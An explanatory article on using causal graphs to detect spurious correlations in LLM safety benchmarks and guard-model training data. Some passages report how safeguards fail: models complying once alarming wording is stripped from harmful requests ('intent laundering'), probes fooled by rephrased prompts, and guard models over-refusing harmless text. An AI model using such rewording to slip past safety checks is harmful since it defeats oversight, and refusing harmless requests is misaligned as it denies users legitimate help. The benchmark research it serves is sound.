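# Causal graphs for finding spurious correlations in AI safety benchmarks

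## Safety benchmarks and causal graphs

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, with labels and a scoring rule, that researchers use to test whether an AI system behaves safely. Most benchmarks test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants. Some prompts ask for something harmful, such as help breaking into a computer. Others are harmless requests that a good system should answer.

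A prompt feature is any measurable property of a prompt other than what it asks for, such as length, tone, dialect or word choice. A feature may correlate with the label "harmful" because it is part of what makes a prompt harmful, or only because of how the data was collected. The second kind of correlation is loosely called spurious, though the word has several competing definitions. A table of correlations can't distinguish the two cases. A causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, can distinguish them if the person drawing it knows how the prompts and labels were produced, which domain experts often know better than statisticians.

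The parts of this method come from causal inference, text classification, epidemiology and research on safety datasets. No published study seems to have used a causal graph drawn by experts to produce a corrected safety benchmark for LLMs, so a worked example of the full method has to be invented.

### How a benchmark comes about

Building a safety benchmark starts with finding or writing prompts. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. People wrote 70 of them by hand, mostly the same researchers who wrote the accompanying papers. Another 26 used templates. HolisticBias, a test for social bias, combines 26 sentence patterns with around 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 were generated entirely by LLMs, and 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some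 or all of their prompts from older ones. Very few datasets contain requests that ordinary users typed into a working system. Each of these sources can introduce its own patterns of wording, and a benchmark that draws on several sources can contain the patterns of each.

Each prompt then gets a harm label, either "harmful" or "harmless". Annotators may label the prompts one by one, but often a prompt's label depends only on its source. For example, a team that takes prompts from a published list of malicious instructions labels them all harmful.

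Next the researchers put the prompts to a model, and a person or a second LLM, called a judge model, scores the responses. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, is typical. Two judge models rate every response on a five-point scale, and the leaderboard averages their ratings (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, 2026). Which behaviour earns credit depends on the prompt's harm label. Under the judge instructions printed in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the model should refuse a prompt labelled harmful and answer one labelled benign. Refusing a prompt labelled benign counts as over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. If the label is wrong, the judge therefore gives credit for the wrong behaviour.

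The last step is usually to calculate a proportion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks (79%) use pass/fail rates as their main or only measure.

### Intent, label, response and verdict

Four different variables in this process are called "harm", and they are easily confused. The first is the writer's intent, which only the writer observes. Someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password may want to steal a connection, or may have the neighbour's permission but no way of reaching them. The second is the harm label, which is somebody's judgement of the text. The third is the model's response, since one model may refuse the question and another may list the steps. The fourth is the judge's verdict on that response.

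Researchers often separate the label from the response but seldom treat intent as a separate variable. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), who test models in Chinese, insist in *Who Judges the Judges?* that a risky query followed by a clean refusal is a safe outcome. However, their definition of a risky query combines the user's intent, the topic and the requested behaviour. This is harmless for most scoring purposes, but in causal analysis it obscures the difference between intent, which exists before the prompt, and the label, which comes after it.

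The best evidence on the gap between prompt labels and the harmfulness of responses comes from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They took 6,000 prompts from four public sources, kept the original labels, and had seven open-weight models answer every prompt. A judge model then marked whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Dropping 56 unclear cases left 41,944 prompt-response pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. The label matched the judge model's verdict on 50.46% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

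Those last two figures make the labels look less useful than they are. Because 53% of prompts are labelled malicious and under 4% of responses are harmful, agreement cannot rise much above 51%. The published rates imply that roughly 97% of the harmful responses came from prompts labelled malicious. The label therefore helps predict where harm will occur, but it does not determine whether harm occurs, since at least 93% of the responses to those prompts were safe. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from any model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven. The label was the same for every model, so it cannot explain why the models responded differently to the same prompt.

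The exact size of the gap may not carry over to other benchmarks. "Malicious" has two meanings in this corpus. For 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts, it means a prompt injection, a text that tries to override a system's instructions but need not ask for anything dangerous. The models were also fairly small, at 2 to 27 billion parameters. Measuring harmful responses also depends on judgment. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, one human annotator found 161 harmful responses and the other found 103.

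The same responses can receive different safety verdicts depending on the judge model and the wording of its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one set of responses to HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, and had a single judge model score them under 12 differently worded instructions that used the same definition of harm. For one model, DeepSeek V3, the harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. This range is evidence of instability, but Zhang had no human labels to show which rate was most accurate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that different judge models gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that judges performed worse on matters like financial advice than on explicit violence.

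### What a spurious feature does to a score

Suppose half of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts come from red-teamers, people whose job is to provoke bad behaviour, and half come from a log of ordinary chats. Red-teamers mostly write commands, and chat users mostly ask questions. Annotators, ignoring phrasing, label 80% of the red-team prompts and 20% of the chat prompts as harmful.

| Source | Phrasing | Prompts | Harmful label |
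|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Command | 450 | 360 |
| Red team | Question | 50 | 40 |
| Chat log | Command | 50 | 10 |
| Chat log | Question | 450 | 90 |

A model that refuses every command and answers every question is right on 370 harmful commands and 370 harmless questions, so it scores 74% without using the content of the prompts. It would answer all 500 harmful prompts if they were rephrased as questions, and refuse all 500 harmless prompts if they were rephrased as commands. Neither failure is visible in the 74% score. A guard model, which classifies a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless, could learn the same shortcut if it were trained on these labels.

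Benchmark designers have also met this problem outside safety. *CausalFlip* (2026) tests causal reasoning. If each part of its dataset had used a single causal structure, the answer to one question template would always have been "No" and the answer to another always "Yes", so a model could have answered from the template alone. *CausalFlip* therefore includes added questions with a different causal structure, which break the link between template and answer.

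In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' checklist asks builders to test whether a model's failures correlate with something other than the intended target. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the reviewers did not count spurious features, so the review is evidence of how builders check their benchmarks but gives little evidence of how common spurious correlations are.

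Two studies of benchmark scores offer similar but less direct evidence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that shared a design element, such as the answer format, sometimes ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks said to measure the same concept. Stewart and colleagues found that a single tendency to refuse could not account for the HarmBench results of 81 models. Three tendencies, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, predicted held-out results better (a log-loss of 0.258, against 0.322 for the best statistical model with one tendency, where lower is better). Neither study's result identifies a spurious feature, and in HarmBench, requests for song lyrics and requests for weapons may just be different kinds of harm.

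### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph shows which variables behind such a benchmark affect which others. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The nodes are variables, each arrow stands for a direct causal effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. One variable has a causal effect on another if setting the first to a different value would change the probabilities of the second. The graph for the invented benchmark is small.

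```
        source of the prompt
           /            \
          v              v
      phrasing       harm label
```

The graph has an arrow from source to phrasing because red-teamers and chat users phrase things differently, and an arrow from source to harm label because they ask for different things. A fuller graph would put the content of the request between source and label. Leaving out an arrow from phrasing to harm label means assuming that annotators would give a request the same label however it was phrased.

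A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. A path is open if it lets correlation through and blocked if it doesn't. Holding a variable fixed, which means comparing only prompts that share its value, can block an open path or open a blocked one. The effect depends on which of three ways the arrows meet at that variable.

In a chain, the arrows all point the same way, as in intent → request → harm label. The writer's intent affects what the prompt requests, and the annotator labels the prompt based on that request. The request is a mediator, meaning that intent affects the label through it. The path is open, so prompts from malicious writers are labeled harmful more often. Holding the request fixed blocks the path. Among people who send the same question about the Wi-Fi, intent doesn't help predict the label.

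In a fork, the arrows point outwards from the middle variable, as in phrasing ← source → harm label. The source is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Ganguly and colleagues give the standard example of chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, which correlate across countries, perhaps because prosperity raises both. A fork is open until the middle variable is held fixed. In the invented table, 74% of commands and 26% of questions are labelled harmful. The correlation disappears within each source, where commands and questions have the same rate of harmful labels, 80% in the red-team prompts and 20% in the chat log.

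In a collider, by contrast, two arrows point into the middle variable, a common effect, and the path is blocked until someone holds that variable fixed. Suppose alarming words and harmful requests are unrelated in a pool of 400 prompts, with 100 prompts in each of the four combinations. A team keeps a prompt if it contains an alarming word or asks for something harmful, and discards the 100 that do neither. Among the 300 it keeps, half of the prompts with alarming words are harmful, and all of those without them are. The selection alone has made alarming words a sign of harmlessness. Holding an effect of the collider fixed can also create such an association.

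On a longer path, the same rules apply at each intermediate variable, and a block at any one of them blocks the whole path.

The graph also shows how observing a feature differs from setting it. Observing that a prompt is a command means selecting it from the prompts as they were collected. In the invented benchmark, the probability that such a prompt has a harmful label, written P(harmful | command), is 74%. Setting the phrasing means turning every prompt into a command, whoever wrote it, without changing the request. The probability of a harmful label is then written P(harmful | do(command)), where do(X) can be used for any variable X. On the graph, setting the phrasing removes the arrow that points into it, because the source no longer influences how the prompt reads. This removes the fork, so nothing connects phrasing to the label. Half the prompts still come from red-teamers, with 80%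 labeled harmful, and half from the chat log, with 20% labeled harmful, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. Turning every prompt into a question also gives 50%, so phrasing has no effect on the label, although it predicts the label rather well.

To get from the first kind of number to the second without rewriting any prompts, we need to know which variables to hold fixed. The backdoor criterion is a rule for identifying these variables from the graph, but it only works if the graph is correct. Someone with only the pooled figures, 74% and 26%, and no record of where each prompt came from could explain them just as well with a single arrow from phrasing to harm label.

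## What makes a correlation with a harm label spurious

Most researchers would call a correlation between commands and harm labels spurious if it existed only because red-teamers write more commands, but they would give different reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by the reason given for calling a correlation spurious. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal, but only 12 of the papers (4%) used that test. In 126 papers (44%), the reason was that the correlation fails on new data, and in 104 (36%), it was that the correlation is irrelevant to the task.

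The choice of definition matters because it can change whether a word counts as spurious. For example, imagine a pool of 200 prompts, half from red-teamers and half from programmers.

| The prompt asks how to | Red-teamers | Programmers | Harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill a person | 80 | 0 | Harmful |
| kill a Python process | 10 | 10 | Harmless |
| describe a person | 10 | 10 | Harmless |
| describe a Python process | 0 | 80 | Harmless |

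Annotators label each prompt only by what it requests. Red-teamers write "please" in 10% of their prompts and programmers in 90% of theirs, whatever they ask for. Of the prompts that contain "kill", 80% are labeled harmful, and none of the other prompts are. Of the prompts that contain "please", 8% are labeled harmful, compared with 72% of those without it.

### Common causes and new settings

Under the statistical definition, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause. The correlation between "please" and the harm label comes entirely from a common cause, the source of the prompt. Within each source, the share of harmful prompts is the same with or without the word, at 80% for the red-teamers' prompts and zero for the programmers'.

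The correlation between "kill" and the harm label is partly spurious. If someone changed the verb to "kill" in all 200 prompts, the 100 about a person, or 50%, would be harmful. If they changed every verb to "describe", none would be. The word therefore raises the harm rate by 50 percentage points by changing what the prompt asks for. The observed gap is 80 points, and the other 30 arise because red-teamers tend to write about killing and about people in the same prompt.

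The more popular definition depends on whether a correlation holds in new settings. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) defines a spurious correlation as one that a model learns from its data but that doesn't hold under "natural" changes in the data. Chipping the edges of a stop sign counts as a natural change, but making it green doesn't. Applied to the pool, this test can give the opposite answer to the causal one. In the log of a coding assistant, where people mostly kill processes, the correlation between "kill" and harm would almost vanish, although the word has a real effect. In a second benchmark from the same two groups of writers, "please" would predict the label as well as before, although it has no effect. Bell and Wang give an example from nature of a stable correlation like this. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the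 phase of the moon, so one predicts the other, but moving the water would not change the light.

Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely say which new settings they mean. No correlation can generalise to every possible setting, so requiring that would make all correlations spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This definition also needs to specify the setting, because "please" predicts the label very well in this pool.

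Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the causal and new-settings definitions will often agree. A change of setting usually alters only a few parts of a causal system, and in language the frequencies of words and phrases vary more than their meanings do. Correlations without a causal basis are therefore the most likely to fail in a new setting. This seems right for "please" over the long run. But the 80% figure for "kill" also depends on a frequency, how often the word occurs with "person", so a move to the coding assistant would change that figure but not the annotators' rule about the whole request.

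### Every single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view: in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which

```
p(y | x_i) = 0.5   for every feature x_i
```

where *y* is one of two labels and *x_i* is the presence of a word. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. Reviewers mostly use it as praise, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and judges the whole sentence.

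They explain how real datasets depart from this ideal with a simple model of biased collection. A person draws examples from a balanced supply and, when a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, throws the example away with probability *r*. Of the remaining examples that contain the word, a share 1/(2 − *r*) have the other label. In the invented pool, "kill" would reach its 80% rate if writers discarded three out of four harmless prompts containing the word (*r* = 0.75). Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the rate back to 50%.

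The model leads to a test. For a word that occurs *n* times and goes with one label in a share *p̂* of cases, the statistic is

```
z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)
```

The test gives 6 for "kill" with the harmful label and 8.4 for "please" with the harmless one. Both are well above the threshold of about 5 that a cautious analyst would use when testing 28,000 words at once, as Gardner and colleagues did on one dataset. The test is good at finding words to investigate, but it ranks "please", which has no effect, above "kill", which has a large one.

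Gardner and colleagues accept that a system meant only to classify reviews accurately would do well to use "amazing". They are concerned with whether a machine understands language, which is reasonable for a benchmark, because a model that reacts to "kill" alone should not score well. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that it is arbitrary to balance only single words. If the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative, each word appears equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs as well would move the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. In the invented pool, "kill" with "person" is the harmful request itself, so balancing that pair would mean labelling half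 of the requests to kill a person as harmless.

They also defend default readings. Much of what people mean goes unstated, so a reader who lacks context has to rely on what a phrase usually means. A guard model that sees only "How do I kill him?" lacks that context, so it would be odd to train it to treat "kill" as uninformative.

### Necessary features and sufficient features

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) draws a more useful distinction between two types of dependence. In type 1, the correlation comes from a confounder. For example, "Titanic" may correlate with praise in film reviews because a search engine returns favourable reviews of famous films, but replacing the title with another doesn't change the sentiment. In type 2, the word affects the label through its meaning. "Not" may correlate with criticism because it changes what the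 review means, so even a human reader has to take it into account. A word can have both types of dependence, as "kill" does.

To measure the difference they use two quantities from the theory of causation, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS):

```
PN = P( Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y  |  X_i = x_i,  X_−i = x_−i,  Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X_i = x_i) = y  |  X_i ≠ x_i,  X_−i = x_−i,  Y ≠ y )
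```

Here *X_i* is the feature, *X_−i* is the rest of the text, and *Y(X_i = x_i)* is the label the text would have if the feature were set to *x_i*. PN is the probability that removing the feature from a text that has both the feature and the label would change the label. PS is the probability that adding the feature to a text that has neither would produce the label. Averaging over texts gives one PN and one PS for each feature. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which is zero only if the feature is sufficient in every context.

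"Please" has a PN and a PS of 0 for the harmless label, so its spuriousness is 1. For "kill" and the harmful label, PN is 1 because changing "kill a person" to "describe a person" always changes the label. PS is 0.2 because adding "kill" to the 100 prompts without it makes only the 20 about a person harmful. The spuriousness of "kill" is therefore 0.8, close to that of "please". If 80 of those 100 prompts had been about people, its spuriousness would have been 0.2. The measure depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the word, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to criticise the mix.

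Joshi and colleagues admit that the definition may be too strict, because context can change the effect of almost any feature in language, which would make all features spurious. That is close to Gardner and colleagues' starting position. Joshi and colleagues suggest that, in practice, one might not count features with a high PS as spurious. For a benchmark builder, PN is probably more useful, since it indicates whether a model ought to ignore the feature.

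Their experiments support this. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared a "!!" they had added to some examples, which has a PN of zero, with the share of words the two sentences had in common, which has a high PN. After balancing the labels, they trained the model only on examples with a feature and tested it on examples without it, then did the reverse. Accuracy varied widely for word overlap but hardly at all for "!!". Erasing word overlap from the model's internal representation also cut its accuracy sharply, while erasing "!!" had little effect. RoBERTa is a small model by present standards, so the size of the losses may not carry over to current guard models. Guard models would still need features with a high PN, because one that can't detect "kill" can't tell the first row of the table from the third.

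Some recent work targets the cues that remain once the necessary words are removed. *UNMASK* (2026) has an LLM propose patterns that are common in a dataset but "not logically necessary" for the task. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts and treats the remaining cues as the triggers that make models refuse harmless requests. But a remaining cue can still be necessary to the harm. Removing "kill" from "How do I kill a person?" leaves "person", which is as necessary to the harm as "kill" is, since the same question about a Python process is harmless.

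### Uninformative features and invariant predictions

Eisenstein shows that whether a word predicts a label is separate from whether the label depends on the word. His toy reviews have three parts, such as "the pizza", "turned out to be" and "delicious", and only the last two affect the sentiment. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts praise, although swapping it for "sushi" never changes a label. If half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones use a negated verb, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it.

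The same thing can happen to "kill". If we add 400 harmful prompts about other crimes that don't contain the word, 80% of prompts are labeled harmful whether or not they contain "kill", so the correlation is gone. Changing "kill" to "describe" would still turn 80 harmful prompts into harmless ones. A team that looked only at correlations would report that it had fixed the problem with the word.

In Eisenstein's toy language, all words are uninformative about the label only at one exact setting of the frequencies, and a richer grammar would add more conditions. He concludes that almost every word in a real dataset will correlate with the label to some degree. The correlations worth removing are those where a plausible causal model implies that changing the word would not change the label. Someone who knows the subject has to supply that model.

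### Whether the text causes the label

So far the causal arrow has pointed from the text to the label, which is right when an annotator reads a prompt and then judges it. If the outcome of interest is the writer's intent, the arrow points from the outcome to the text, because the intent causes the text.

A model can predict an effect from its cause, which researchers call causal learning, or a cause from its effect, which they call anti-causal learning. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends recording the causal direction when collecting new language data. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) warns that some language tasks mix the two directions or have no clear direction.

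Which information is relevant depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. If occupation and malice are unrelated among users of a chat assistant, programmers are still less likely than others to be malicious among the users who ask how to kill all the children of a parent, since a computer process can have "children". Occupation and intent both affect what people write, so the text is a collider, and conditioning on it makes the two correlate. Given the text, occupation therefore helps predict the writer's intent, but not the label from an annotator who sees only the words.

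Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out what each direction implies for a model that ignores some feature *Z*. They call a model *f* counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

```
f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))   for all values z and z′
```

where *X(z)* is the text as it would have been with *Z* set to *z*. Nobody observes both versions of a naturally occurring text, so they look for patterns that an invariant model would leave in ordinary data. When the label causes the text, an invariant guard model must flag prompts with and without the feature at equal rates within each label, taking the harmful and the harmless prompts separately. When the text causes the label and a confounder links the feature to the label, the rates must be equal over all prompts together. If the link comes from the selection of examples instead, and the feature tells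 us nothing more about the label once that link is removed, equality within each label is again the right pattern.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, with a penalty for departing from one pattern or the other. The penalty that matched the causal direction made the model less sensitive to edits of the feature. On product reviews where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without a penalty.

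These patterns are necessary for invariance but don't prove it, and they rest on the assumption that the part of the text the feature doesn't affect is statistically independent of the feature. Safety benchmarks often break this assumption. The invented pool does, because its red-teamers both make more harmful requests and leave out "please". A perfect guard model, which flags the 80 requests to kill a person and nothing else, is unaffected by "please". It still flags 8% of the prompts with the word and 72% of those without, so it fails the test of equal overall rates. Training it to pass would make it miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their method discards more information than it should.

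Experts can also disagree about the direction of the causal arrow between text and label. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "not" often appears with the label "contradiction". Crowdworkers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so Veitch and colleagues treat the text as an effect of the label. Joshi and colleagues draw the arrow from the words to the label. Safety benchmarks can contain data produced in either order. A red-teamer who sets out to write a harmful prompt has the label in mind before writing, while an annotator who sorts a chat log labels existing text.

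### Hard cases

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test of over-refusal, is the source of the contrast between killing a process and killing a person. It has 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. "Kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person", which keeps the verb and changes its object. This shows that "kill" isn't sufficient for harm, but testing whether the word is necessary would require changing the verb. A model that flags every "kill" fails on the harmless prompt, and one that has learned to disregard the word has trouble with the harmful one.

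Some guard models still react to words typical of prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing such words. The guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%, and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts. The prompts with three trigger words may also differ from the others in other ways, so the extra words may not account for the whole rise.

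"How did the machine gun change trench warfare?" is a harmless question, and "How do I build a machine gun?" is not. If the outcome is whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon, the weapon's name is necessary in the second question and insufficient in the first, just like "kill". But if annotators are nervous about weapons and mark both questions harmful, the name has a direct causal effect on the label and may even be sufficient for it. Its correlation with the label is then genuine by the causal definition, even though the name doesn't show whether answering the question would be dangerous.

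If a policy bans a slur in all contexts, the slur is sufficient for the harmful label, even with no request attached. It would then not be spurious under Joshi and colleagues' definition, but under a strict reading of Gardner and colleagues, every predictive word would be spurious, including the slur. Gardner and colleagues do allow exceptions. In their analysis of grammar, they say that some strongly predictive word pairs are not artifacts, because the pair almost determines the answer. If the policy instead bans abusing people, the slur is no longer sufficient, since someone may quote it to ask whether it is offensive, and annotators may also mistake ordinary dialect for abuse.

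In the table below, "yes" means the correlation is spurious by the definition in the column heading. The verdicts on the weapon and the slur assume the invented policies and annotators just described.

| Feature and outcome | Common cause | Fails in new settings | Any single word | Not always sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please"; annotator's label | Yes | If the mix of writers changes | Yes | Yes |
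| "Kill"; annotator's label | Partly | Yes, in a coding log | Yes | Yes |
| Weapon's name; label from nervous annotators | No | If calmer annotators take over | Yes | No |
| Weapon's name; whether an answer helps build it | Perhaps partly | Yes, in a history forum | Yes | Yes |
| Slur; breach of a total ban | No | No, while the ban stands | Yes, unless exempt | No |

The two rows for the weapon's name concern the same word in the same prompts, and only the outcome differs. A graph with a node labelled "harm" would hide this difference, so whoever draws it has to decide first whether the node represents the writer's intent, the annotator's label or the consequence of an answer. For some benchmarks the choice makes little practical difference. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for adapting LLM safety checks to new policies without retraining, takes the ground truth of *XSTest* to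 be the prompt's intent. It expects very few labels to change under two other moderation policies if the judges respect intent, with most disagreement over safe but sensitive prompts.

With the nervous annotators, though, the choice determines which repair would work. Collecting prompts from a better mix of sources would not weaken the effect of a weapon's name on their labels, since they would react to the name in the new prompts too. The team would have to relabel the prompts with different annotators or clearer instructions.

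## Confounders found in safety datasets

To show that confounding explains a correlation between a feature and a harm label, a study has to identify a common cause of both. It also has to show that the feature makes no difference to the label among prompts that share that cause. Studies of safety data rarely do both. Most test a classifier and examine its mistakes, which are only indirect evidence about its training labels.

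### Harmful and harmless prompts from different collections

Many sets of harmful prompts contain no harmless ones, so a team training a detector has to get those elsewhere, often from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions for training chat assistants. The team labels every prompt from the harmful set as harmful and every prompt from Alpaca or Dolly as harmless. The causal graph is the same as for the invented benchmark of red-teamers and chat users, except that here the source completely determines the label.

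In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied what detectors learn from data like this. Their detectors were probes, small classifiers that read an LLM's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) instead of the prompt itself. They took harmful prompts from seven collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless prompts from four, including Alpaca and Dolly. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection, holding back a fifth of the prompts for testing. Accuracy on the held-back prompts was above 98% for every combination.

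A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, did almost as well, scoring between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. But this is weak evidence of confounding, because harmful requests would differ in vocabulary from harmless ones even in a well-designed dataset.

The probes did much worse on collections they had not seen. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca plus one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, using seven LLMs with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes still recognised 79% to 95% of Dolly's prompts as harmless, but they caught at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. One probe caught none in HarmBench. Phrasing may be part of the reason, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to treat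 instructions as harmless would fail in this way. However, the collections also differ in topic, so these figures can't establish whether phrasing contributed.

To get closer to a cause, Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in the harmful prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned prompts are harmless, so a good detector should not flag them. The probes' accuracy fell from between 98.6% and 100% on the original prompts to between 8% and 37% on the cleaned ones, so they wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts. GPT-4o then rephrased some of the cleaned prompts to remove the sentence patterns typical of the harmful collections, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

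This is good evidence that the probes relied on sentence patterns that don't make a request harmful. We also know that the common cause is the source of the prompts, because the labels came from it. The size of the effect is less certain. The cleaning instructions required replacements that sound like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, so some cleaned prompts are probably strange English. GPT-4o wrote all the altered prompts, and its style may also have affected the results.

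The LLMs could identify harmful prompts without the shortcut. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four collections. The probes used activations from the same models, but in their training data, sentence patterns predicted the label as well as harmfulness did.

Statistical adjustment can't repair a dataset in which all the harmful prompts come from one source and all the harmless ones from another. The adjustment formula for confounders compares prompts within each source, where the label never varies, so it would give an effect of zero for every feature, including a request for a bomb. That correctly describes how the team that built the dataset assigned the labels, but it doesn't help decide which features a detector should use. The team would need some harmless prompts from the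 source of the harmful ones, or some harmful prompts from the other source.

### Alarming words

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests. They found a lot of openly alarming language, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely write like this, because it would give them away. That is plausible, but the counts don't test this because they cover only the two benchmarks.

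The likely graph begins with the prompt writers' aim, which was presumably to produce requests that any safe model should refuse. That aim affected both what they asked for, which determines the label, and how bluntly they asked. Some blunt words, such as "steal" and "kill", also often change what a prompt requests, so part of their correlation with harm is genuine. "Step-by-step", another phrase on Golchin and Wetter's list, could just as easily appear in a request for a recipe.

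Every prompt in AdvBench and HarmBench is harmful, though, so alarming words can't correlate with the harm label within either dataset. The correlation appears only when a team adds harmless prompts from a source with milder wording. The source is then the confounder, as it was for the probes, and wording is one of the features that vary with it.

Golchin and Wetter also found that models which had refused nearly all the original prompts complied with most of the versions that lacked the alarming language. If those versions really make the same requests, the models' refusals depend heavily on wording, and a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. The pattern they found is suspicious enough to justify checking for confounded harm labels in any benchmark that mixes these prompts with harmless ones, but it doesn't show that the labels are confounded, since they never changed. Golchin and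 Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI systems and so has an interest in the finding that existing datasets are poor.

Their figures on repetition are easier to interpret. They compared every pair of prompts within each benchmark and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-copies of another prompt. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a sample of mathematics problems of the same size. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at that threshold, compared with 3.5% for its mathematics sample.

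Repeated prompts make correlations look more certain than they are. The *z* statistic that Gardner and colleagues use to test single words is calculated as if each prompt were independent evidence, and it grows with the square root of the number of prompts. If every prompt in a dataset had one exact copy, *z* would be about 1.4 times too large.

### Refusals in guard-model training data

Guard models that judge responses learn from prompt-response pairs in which the response has its own label. These labels can be confounded in the same way as the harm labels on prompts.

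Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two widely used training sets. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". GR-Train has 43,074 such responses, including 19,750 refusals, only 114 (0.58%) of them labeled "harmful".

The common cause is probably the model that wrote the response. Developers often get harmless responses from safety-trained LLMs, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from LLMs without safety training. The graph then has an arrow from the writing model to refusal wording, and a path from the writing model through the content of the response to the label. Feng and colleagues infer this from how developers usually build such datasets. In their audit, they counted labels and didn't trace each response to the model that wrote it.

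Much of the correlation between refusal phrases and safe labels is genuine, however. A response that only refuses contains nothing harmful, and a guard model should pass it. The correlation becomes misleading when a response contains a refusal phrase but also gives the harmful information. WildGuardMix has no examples of this and GR-Train has hardly any, so training on them does little to teach a guard model to distinguish the phrase from the content.

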